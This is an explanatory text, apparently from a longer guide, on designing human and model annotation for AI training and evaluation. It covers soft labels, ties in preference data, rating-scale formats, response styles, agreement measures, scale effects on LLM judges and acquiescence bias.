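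An optional answer also leaves blanks that are hard to interpret. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea*. "No emotion" was one of the options, but one assistant left almost 90% of the sentences blank. If the blanks count as "no", this assistant's agreement with the other two was about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 sentences the assistant did label, agreement was 0.38 with one and 0.39 with the other, not far below the 0.49 between those two. Ohman and Koufakou therefore treat the blanks as missing data. Requiring an answer for every sentence, with "unsure" as an option, would have avoided this ambiguity.

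### Ties and weak preferences

Raters often compare two chatbot replies and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce ones that people prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

R is the score of a reply. A rater is equally likely to choose either reply if the two scores are equal, and should choose A about 88% of the time if A's score is 2 higher.

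Let d be A's score minus B's, and let y be the recorded label, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. With the usual loss, a training step changes d in proportion to y − σ(d). If a rater finds A slightly better and would choose it six times out of ten, the effect of that judgement depends on how the form records it.

| Recorded as | y | Push when the gap is 0 | Push when the gap is 2 | Push stops at a gap of |
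|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full win for A | 1 | +0.50 | +0.12 | No finite value |
| Slight preference for A | 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.28 | 0.41 |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |

When two replies have equal scores, the full win pushes the scores apart five times as strongly as the slight preference does, and it keeps pushing them apart after the model has become far more certain than the rater was. A tie pulls the scores together, so a developer who discards ties loses evidence that two replies are about equally good.

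Full wins do less damage when several people judge the same pair. If six of ten raters choose A, the six pushes up and four pushes down balance at a gap of 0.41, as with the label of 0.6. When each pair has only one judgement, the balancing pushes have to come from other pairs that the model treats as similar. More raters don't help if they all find A slightly better and reliably say so, because ten such raters produce ten wins for A, the same record as if B were useless.

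*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has data on how stable slight preferences are. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the user and the other did not. The form had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, 148 (18%) were ties. Ties would probably be more common in everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs that differed substantially.

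Those ties could have decided the study's main comparison. When the model had ordinary instructions about using the stored facts, people preferred the personalised reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the other reply in 41.9%, with 19.4% ties. If the form had forced a choice and 59% of the ties had gone to the personalised reply, people would have preferred it in more than half of the comparisons.

Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

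| First answer | Preferred the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Even people who had called a reply much better failed to prefer it again about a quarter of the time. Slight preferences held up 15 points less often, but the sample is small. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 22 points, even if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, and they come from only ten people. The repeat test supports treating slight preferences with caution but gives only a rough idea of how much less they should count.

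The researchers therefore trained their reward model using only the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 821 judgements. The reward model predicted the user's choice on these pairs 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a model judge without special training. Using only these pairs gives cleaner data, but it doesn't show how well the reward model handles close calls, which together with ties made up almost two thirds of the judgements. The researchers could instead have kept the slight preferences and given them a label such as 0.6.

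### What a soft label changes in training

The same arithmetic applies to single items. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call the driving-test reply toxic, and a classifier gives "toxic" a probability p. Developers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which for two options is

$$L = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

Here q is the label. A hard label, which records only the majority answer, sets q to 1. A soft label sets it to 0.6.

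| Classifier's probability of "toxic" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard label, the classifier can always reduce its loss by becoming more certain, whereas the soft-label loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.60 and rises steeply after that. The soft-label loss equals the average loss over the 100 individual votes, so training on the hard label amounts to ignoring 40 of them.

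Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, showed that this matters in practice. They collected 511,400 single choices for 10,000 small photographs, about 51 per photograph, and trained eight kinds of image classifier on the vote shares. Compared with training on the usual hard labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other photographs from the same collection, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set that included zebras under "horse". Cross-entropy improved more, falling by 29% and 38% respectively, because the classifiers were much less confident when they were wrong.

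### Many votes or a few probabilities

Most teams can't afford fifty-one raters per item. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked fewer people for more information each. For 1,000 of the same photographs, mostly ones that had divided raters, participants named the most likely category and its probability. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out.

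Votes and probabilities can give very different soft labels. In an example from Collins and colleagues, every rater is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. All of them vote for the first, so the votes suggest complete certainty, while their average probability for it is only 51%. Votes can also suggest doubt when every rater is certain. Ying and colleagues argue that pooled votes can represent individual doubt only if they behave like independent draws from the same beliefs, which votes on The Dress do not. Averaging probabilities doesn't fix this, since two equal groups that are certain of opposite answers also average 50%, so the only remedy is to keep each person's label.

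In the experiment, about six raters giving probabilities were roughly as useful as 51 giving votes. Classifiers trained on averaged probabilities had a cross-entropy of 1.37 against held-out vote shares, compared with 1.33 for those trained on averaged votes, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers instead used one randomly chosen person's label at each training step, the figures were 1.28 for probabilities and 1.29 for votes.

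Collecting probabilities required fewer raters but more total time. A rater took a median of 32 seconds per photograph to give probabilities, compared with 1.8 seconds to vote. Six raters giving probabilities therefore spent about 192 seconds on a photograph, about twice the 92 seconds that 51 voters needed. Probabilities make more sense when raters are scarce, for example when they are doctors, than when a team can hire a crowd.

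It is also uncertain how much the probabilities themselves contributed. Collins and colleagues simulated a simpler form in which raters named their top two categories without numbers, and assigned half of the probability to each. Cross-entropy was 1.30 with this form and 1.28 with all the information, with margins of error of about 0.06. They conclude that relative probabilities help, and most of their measures support this, but the differences are small. They estimate that six raters would take 77 seconds per photograph with the simpler form, less time than collecting 51 votes. The actual form also asked raters to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, so a "70%" may partly be a forecast of other people's votes.

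### How many raters are enough

The number of raters needed depends on what the labels are for. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Kohli trained language classifiers on soft labels built from random subsets of these votes. Kullback–Leibler divergence measured how closely a classifier's probabilities matched the human vote shares. The correlation between the entropy of its probabilities and that of the votes measured how well its uncertainty tracked which items people disagreed on. Kohli repeated the experiment on 990 chatbot conversations, using safe-or-unsafe ratings from at least 58 people per conversation.

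The total improvement is the gain from replacing hard labels with soft labels built from all the votes. The table shows the share of that gain achieved with each number of raters.

| Raters per item | Sentence pairs: match to votes | Sentence pairs: finding disputed items | Safety: match to votes | Safety: finding disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
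| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Small samples of raters often fail to separate disputed items from clear ones. If 60% of people would call a reply toxic, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, making the reply look clear. If 90% would call it toxic, they will be unanimous 73% of the time. A unanimous vote from three raters is therefore weak evidence that an item is clear. Ten raters would be unanimous on the first reply less than 1% of the time.

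A team that wants realistic probabilities can thus get most of the benefit from about ten raters per item, or even three, but one that wants to send disputed cases to a human moderator should plan for 20 or more. The exact numbers may not apply to tasks with more options. Kohli also kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is better to collect 3,000 ratings from three raters each on 1,000 items or from ten raters each on 300.

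Label smoothing is a free alternative to collecting soft labels from people. It takes some probability away from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the options. It changes every label by the same amount, so a developer who used it to turn a hard "toxic" label into 60/40 would also get 60/40 for obvious insults. In Kohli's experiment, smoothing improved the match to the human votes but didn't help the classifiers find disputed items. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, about the same as with hard labels, compared with 0.64 for soft labels from people.

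### Human and model uncertainty as training targets

A model's probabilities can also serve as soft labels, and unlike smoothing, they differ from item to item. Pavlovic and colleagues tested such labels on digit images that a generative model had made by blending two digits and another model had labelled with its probabilities. About six people relabelled each image in a sample, and their majority answer differed from the original label on about a third of the images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

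Classifiers learned the model-made labels easily. On images that people disagreed about, the best of three small networks matched the model-made labels 88% of the time but the human majority only 56% of the time. Its confidence had almost no relation to how many people were unsure. Training it on human soft labels raised its agreement with the human majority to 65%.

Part of that gain comes from new votes correcting wrong labels, not from the use of soft labels. Earlier comparisons, including the one by Peterson and colleagues, did not separate the two effects. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by also training on the new majority answer as a hard label. For the same network, the accuracy gains in percentage points were as follows.

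| Images | Gain from corrected hard labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blended digits, raters unanimous | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| Blended digits, raters disagreed | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Handwritten digits, raters unanimous | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, raters disagreed | −0.2 | 2.9 |

Soft labels had a larger effect on how closely the network's probabilities matched the human ones. On disputed blended digits, the divergence between the two was 1.61 after training on model-made labels, 0.91 with corrected hard labels and 0.48 with human soft labels.

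These experiments used small networks, simple images and one method of making labels with a model. A stronger model might come closer to human uncertainty. A team that wants to use a model's probabilities as soft labels can compare them with human votes collected on a sample of disputed items. Checking clear items would show little, because a single label is usually good enough for those.

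## Graded rating scales for people and model judges

Teams that want more detail than a yes or no, but don't want to ask for probabilities, usually use a graded scale, such as rating toxicity from 1 to 7. Each extra level adds a cut-off, and raters can disagree about where to place each one.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two product reviewers. One gives five stars to anything that isn't bad, and the other saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. Suppose both feel equally positive about a kettle, at 0.70 on a line from 0 to 1.

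| Reviewer | Cut-offs between the five levels | Stars for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 | 5 |
| Strict | 0.20, 0.45, 0.75, 0.95 | 3 |

The ratings differ by two stars although the reviewers agree about the kettle. Identical ratings can be just as misleading, because a five from the generous reviewer may mean 0.56 while a five from the strict one means at least 0.95. The step from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may also be larger or smaller than the next step to "strongly negative", but averaging the numbers treats the two steps as equal.

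### Extreme and middle responding

Some raters favour certain levels of a scale, whatever they are rating. Extreme responding is a tendency to use the end levels disproportionately often, and middle responding is the same tendency for levels around the midpoint. Raters with these different habits may therefore give different ratings to a set of chatbot replies even when their judgements of the replies are the same.

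| Rater | Toxicity ratings, 1 to 7 | Average | Standard deviation | Replies rated 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced cut-offs | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Extreme responder | 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 | 4 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Middle responder | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0 |

The raters' averages are identical, but a team that removed every reply rated 6 or higher would remove none, one or two replies, depending on the rater. A team that looked only at averages would miss this difference.

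The averages match only because these replies are balanced around the midpoint. On a milder set, which the first rater scores 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the same habits would produce averages of 2.8 for the first rater, 1.6 for the extreme responder and 3.6 for the middle responder. The extreme responder would seem much more tolerant than the middle responder, though they have the same opinions.

A common correction is to subtract each rater's own average from their ratings and divide by their standard deviation. This gives all three raters the same spread, but it can't recover distinctions a rater never recorded. The extreme responder's two 7s remain tied, as do the middle responder's three 4s. The correction also assumes that everyone rated a similar mix of replies. If a moderator received mostly abusive replies, they would look harsh, and the correction would wrongly lower their ratings.

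### How many levels, and which ones to name

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. They used scales with 2 to 11 levels and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four levels did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and ability to tell respondents apart. Results improved up to about seven levels. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, recommend four to seven levels and warn against offering more than people can distinguish.

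Arithmetic suggests why the gains from adding levels to a scale run out. Suppose a rater's judgement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the line from 0 to 1. Recording it on a scale with k equal levels adds a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 1/(k√12). If the two errors are independent, the total standard deviation is about √(0.1² + 1/(12k²)), which approaches 0.1 as k grows.

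| Levels | Rounding error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.123 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.108 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.103 |
| 101 | 0.003 | 0.100 |

Going from two levels to seven on a rating scale removes 38% of the total error. Going from seven to 101 removes less than 8% of the remaining error, because almost all of it comes from the rater. A more consistent rater would benefit from more levels.

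Highly reliable ratings can still be poor. Someone who always picks the ends of the scale will do so again next week, which makes their answers repeatable but no more accurate.

Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, measured the habits directly. They randomly gave 1,207 Belgian men one of eight agree–disagree scales. These had four, five, six or seven levels, with words either on every level or only at the two ends. To separate habit from opinion, the researchers used 21 statements on unrelated subjects and calculated

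$$\text{extreme responding} = \ln\frac{\text{answers at either end}+1}{\text{other answers}+1}$$

A person with strong views on only one subject would score low on this measure. Only someone who chose the ends of the scale for nearly every item would approach the maximum of 3.09.

Labelling every level of a rating scale with words reduced extreme responding, probably because the labels draw attention to the levels between the extremes. Adding a midpoint also reduced it, as did adding a third degree of agreement and disagreement. But full labelling increased agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

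The men also rated a statement about a satellite navigation brand, "I would like to try this product". The table shows the share who agreed.

| Levels | Words at the ends only | Words on every level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.3% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 27.3% | 42.7% |

Depending on the rating scale, a marketing department could report that a quarter of men want to try the product, or that three fifths do. Much of the difference comes from whether the scale has a midpoint, because people who choose "neutral" don't count as agreeing. Naming every level on the seven-level scale also raised agreement by 15 percentage points. The share of replies that raters called toxic is the same kind of statistic, so it means little unless the team also publishes the scale.

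Weijters and colleagues recommend a midpoint mainly because it reduced contradictions. They counted a contradiction when someone agreed, or disagreed, with both statements in a pair such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". When every level had a verbal label, contradictions fell from 61.8% on the four-level scale to 10.5% on the five-level one. This drop overstates the benefit, because nearly all of the contradictions came from people disagreeing with both statements, which someone with no feelings about the brand can sensibly do. A midpoint gives such people a better answer, but the drop doesn't show that they were confused without one.

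Weijters and colleagues suggest naming only the ends of a scale in studies of how one thing predicts another, and naming every level when the aim is to report what people think. In their second experiment, 226 British people rated how much they liked various activities on a five-level scale and estimated the probability that they would do them in the next two weeks. Liking explained an average of 47% of the variation in those estimates when only the ends of the liking scale had words, and 36% when every level did. They call this experiment preliminary. People gave the estimates as percentages from 0 to 100, with words only at the ends, which may have favoured the liking scale that also had words only at the ends.

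### Comparing items instead of rating them

Differences in cut-offs disappear if raters compare items with one another. The strict and generous reviewers would both pick the better of two kettles. The drawback of pairwise comparison is that N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, although teams can save work by comparing only a sample of them.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each judgement. Raters see four items and choose the one with the most of some property and the one with the least. If a rater chooses A as the most toxic of four replies and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is usually the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as having the most of the property, minus the share in which they chose it as having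 the least.

Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, used both methods to score how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, scored the terms from each half, and checked how well the two sets of scores matched. Best-worst scaling was more reliable. With three judgements for every term in the list, it was as reliable as the rating scale with ten ratings per term.

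| Method | Judgements for 3,207 terms |
|---|---|
| Every possible pair, once | 5,140,821 |
| Ten ratings per term | 32,070 |
| Best-worst scaling with the same reliability | 9,621 |

Best-worst scaling can need less than a third as many judgements as ratings do, but raters must read four items for each one. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. If this applies to each judgement, three judgements take as long as 13.5 ratings, so the method saves no time. It is more attractive when a team can collect only a few judgements per item, because its advantage in reliability was largest in that case.

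Comparisons also don't measure absolute levels. If all four replies are harmless, the rater still has to pick one as the most toxic. A team can use best-worst scores to rank its chatbots, but it also needs some ratings to find out whether even the worst one is acceptable.

In the graded forced-choice format, people see two statements and mark which fits them better and how strongly. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* (2024) compared versions with two, four and five options against ordinary agreement scales of the same length. The forced-choice versions were less susceptible to response habits, though people found them more demanding. Both formats were about equally reliable with four or five options, but the ordinary scale was more reliable with two. People using the five-option forced-choice version showed only a weak tendency to choose the extreme or middle options,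 and the paper recommends this version when extreme responding is a concern.

The case for comparing chatbot replies instead of rating each one is weaker than developers often assume. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students judged 720 pairs of replies in two ways. They rated each reply from 1 to 5, and at another time they chose the better reply and said whether it was a little or much better. Two people judged each pair. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons.

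This needn't conflict with the results for single words. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so one student could reward helpfulness while another rewarded caution. Comparing replies removes the effect of raters' different cut-offs, but it doesn't make them agree on what they are judging.

Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one of the two formats also did so in the other. A team that uses disagreement to find borderline outputs would therefore get a largely different list if it switched formats.

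### Measuring agreement in scores

When two raters give numbers, ordinary correlation is a poor test of agreement, because it ignores differences in generosity and spread. Many studies use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, instead. It starts from a simple model of a score:

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far item i differs from that average, β is how generous rater j is, and ε is everything else. The version for absolute agreement is the share of all variation that comes from real differences between items:

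$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\operatorname{var}(\alpha)}{\operatorname{var}(\alpha)+\operatorname{var}(\beta)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

With n items and k raters, researchers estimate the three variances as

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)\approx M_E,\qquad \operatorname{var}(\alpha)\approx\frac{M_I-M_E}{k},\qquad \operatorname{var}(\beta)\approx\frac{M_R-M_E}{n}$$

where the mean squares M measure variation between items (I), between raters (R), and what remains (E). In each row below, a person and a model score three replies.

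| Person | Model | Correlation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3, 3.5, 4 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The correlation is perfect in every row, but the ICC is lower when the model is more generous than the person (first row) or uses a narrower range (second row). In the last two rows, the model rates every reply half a point too high, but the ICC is much lower when the replies are similar in quality. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters' scores differ widely or that the items are similar in quality.

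Averaging several raters' scores raises the ICC. Han and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 product reviews in several formats. With both seven named levels and a slider, the ICC was 0.74 for a single rater and 0.96 for the average of ten. The slider's extra positions made no difference, as expected from the arithmetic on rounding. A blank line on which raters had to click gave a lower single-rater ICC of 0.64.

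### Numerical range and model judges

Developers usually choose a model judge's scale by habit. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice matters. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart.

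A model that made the same judgement on every scale would have almost identical scores after rescaling. The models came close on toxic statements and moral choices, with average intraclass correlations (ICCs) across the three scales of 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. They were least consistent on the subjective tasks, judging news summaries and answers to open-ended questions. The average ICC on the open-ended questions, which came from a test called MT-Bench, was 0.74, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral 7B, the smallest model, to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

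To compare models with people, Li and colleagues averaged each group's scores for an item and calculated the ICC between the two averages.

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to answer 73 out of 100 could answer 3.65 out of 5. The experiment therefore varied the numerical range but not the number of available levels, so it doesn't show that fewer levels are better. Raters may still have preferred whole and half numbers, in which case the scales also differed in how many levels people and models used.

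The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to rely on. An ICC near 0.85 from 150 items has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, though comparing scales on the same items is somewhat more precise. The poor result for 0–10 could come from just two or three men who used that scale in an unusual way. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The men's agreement with the models also fell much further than the women's.

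The best scale also varied by task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and the 0–100 scale did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 25 items with human scores, so these exceptions are uncertain too.

On subjective tasks, models' scores can be close to people's even when the ICC is low. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the ICC between people and models was 0.52, compared with 0.86 for toxicity. But the average gap between their scores was smaller on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 13.0%. The MT-Bench answers differed less in quality, so small errors were enough to change their ranking. The low ICC matters for a team that wants to rank similar chatbots, but the average gap is more useful for one that only needs scores within half a point of a human panel's.

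In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff published a broader comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Ten newer reasoning models rated over 500 sentences for sentiment and over 500 for toxicity, using three prompt lengths and four scales. The researchers converted all scores to a 1-to-7 range and compared them with the average ratings of ten or fifteen people.

| Scale given to the model | Average error per sentence, in points | Average size of bias on toxicity, in points |
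|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The scale from −3 to 3 was the clear outlier, and models that used it rated sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because zero looks like "neutral". On this scale a harmless sentence should get −3, and a zero converts to 4, "moderately toxic". If a judge gave zero to one harmless sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3 points. Detailed prompts that explained the levels reduced the problem. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, but by at most 0.29 without this scale.

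The finer scales had smaller errors. This is mostly consistent with the January result in favour of 0–5, because the January judges could use fractions on 0–5, while the October prompts asked for whole numbers on 1–7. Human averages are rarely whole numbers, so a judge limited to whole numbers usually misses them even when its judgement is right. If errors are roughly normal, rounding alone would raise an average error of 0.43 to about 0.49, most of the way to the 0.51 measured on 1–7. The finer scales may therefore have done better largely because they allowed more exact answers.

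The studies also don't establish which range brings judges' scores closest to people's ratings, because the only scale they share is 0–100. In the October study, people rated only on 1–7, so that comparison shows how well a judge's scores convert to a human scale, not how well people and models agree when both use the same one. Both studies find that the format matters more on more subjective tasks, and that no scale suits every judge. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of ten judges on the seven-level scales but eighth to tenth on 0–100. A developer who chooses a judge using one scale may therefore find that it performs poorly on another.

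Averaging over several scales does little to reduce bias. For toxicity, combining three scales with the same model reduced bias by 4.6% when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Combining three different models, with scales and prompts free to vary, reduced it by about 35% on the full set of toxicity ratings and by 37% for sentiment.

### Which reply is better, and by how much

Model judges can also tend towards certain parts of a rating scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which concerns scales used in medicine, cites several studies in which models avoided extreme ratings. This matters in medical screening because the patients who most need attention are often at the end of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a tendency to give a score of 4, so model judges don't always tend towards the midpoint.

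People may use a narrower range of a rating scale than a model judge does. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and a model judge scored how biased chatbot answers were. Their scores generally rose together, but people gave higher scores than the judge to answers it scored low, and somewhat lower scores to answers it scored high. The study attributes this partly to people reading summaries while the judge read the full answers. Random error may also contribute, because the answers a judge scores highest include some it scored too high by accident, and people will tend to rate those lower even if they use the scale in the same way.

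The January study also found that people and models agreed more on how news summaries ranked than on the scores themselves. The correlation between their scores was relatively high, but the ICC was much lower. Similarly, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models comparing pairs of replies agreed moderately with people about which reply was better, but little about how much better.

That last result is weak evidence about current judges. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the labels came from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The researchers treated the reply with lower perplexity as the preferred one and the difference in perplexity as the strength of the preference. But a predictable reply isn't necessarily good, and a large difference in perplexity may not mean a large difference in quality.

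People's judgements of size are not very stable either. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the difference between each student's two ratings with the preference the student stated directly, and found a correlation of only 0.55. Noise in the human scores may therefore explain some of the gap between people and models.

How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Choosing the better of two replies requires only knowing which scored higher. If a larger gap counts for more in training, or if the team removes everything above a fixed score, the distances between scores also matter. The team can then have people score a sample of the same items on the same scale to work out which human score each of the judge's scores corresponds to. This would correct a judge that is consistently too generous or too cautious, but not one that gives the same score to replies people can tell apart.

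## How question wording, order and layout move the answer

A rater might see the question "Is this reply toxic?" or "Is this reply harmless?", with the options yes and no. Someone who finds the driving-test joke toxic should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, but people are somewhat more likely to say yes whichever question they get. The order of the questions and their layout on the screen also affect the answers that people and language models give.

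### Agreement bias in people

A single question can't reveal agreement bias, because a habitual "yes" looks the same as a sincere one. Survey researchers therefore add reversed items, statements that a person with the same opinion should reject. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

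Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's real position, b is the bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so opinion moves the two answers in opposite directions while bias moves both the same way. If F is the average answer to ordinary items and R the average answer to reversed ones, then

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R),\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

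The raters below use a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with a midpoint of 3.

| Rater | "The reply is toxic" | "The reply is harmless" | Estimated position | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

A, B and C have the same opinion, although their answers to the first statement range from 3 to 5. A and D give that statement the same answer, but D has no opinion either way. The method works only if the two statements are true opposites. A rater who finds the joke rude but not toxic might reasonably disagree with both, and the formula would count that as a bias.

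*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate from the survey literature that acquiescence bias is around 10%. With an effect of that size, 52% of people might agree that a reply was harmless while only 42% disagreed that it was toxic. That is enough to reverse a majority, but most of the variation between people's answers still comes from their opinions. When Meyer and colleagues analysed a 300-item personality questionnaire completed by 20,993 people, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people, depending on the trait.

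Agreement bias may come from politeness, since contradicting a statement can feel like contradicting whoever wrote the form. It may also come from low effort, since accepting a plausible statement takes less work than checking it. A third possible cause is selective recall. Raters judging a joke about someone's third failure may think of its cruelty when asked whether it is toxic, and of how friends tease each other when asked whether it is harmless. Anonymous answers should help if raters are being polite, and shorter tasks should help if they are saving effort. If the cause is selective recall, attentive and anonymous raters would still show the bias, and it would be better to ask "Is this reply toxic or harmless?" because that question mentions both sides.

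### Do models share the bias?

Early tests had mixed results. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, for five biases known from surveys. To test for agreement bias, they rewrote 176 two-sided questions to begin with phrases like "wouldn't you agree". No model matched the human pattern on all five biases. Every model also changed its answers in response to typos or scrambled letters, which people ignore. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used reversed items and found a tendency to agree. Its measure of this tendency, which is twice the b in the formula above, was 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4 and close to zero for the average person.

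Braun objected that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous and itself affects people's answers. He tested five later models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks using legal texts. For a contract clause, for example, the neutral question was whether the clause was valid or void, and the other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, changing the neutral question to a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers that meant "void" by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

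His counts support only part of this conclusion. The table shows the answers to the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Chose the first option (such as "valid") when asked neutrally | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the two "yes" shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
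| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, so the last column should be 100%. Four of the five models answered yes too often, which is the opposite of a lean towards "no". Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with how often the model chose the first option. Braun reached his conclusion by comparing them with the second option, "void". Gemma, for example, chose the first option 88% of the time when asked neutrally but answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" only 47% of the time.

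All five models moved away from the first option whenever the question presented it as a statement to judge. They may be reluctant to endorse statements, or they may have favoured the first option in the neutral question because it came first. Some may also have misread "disagree".

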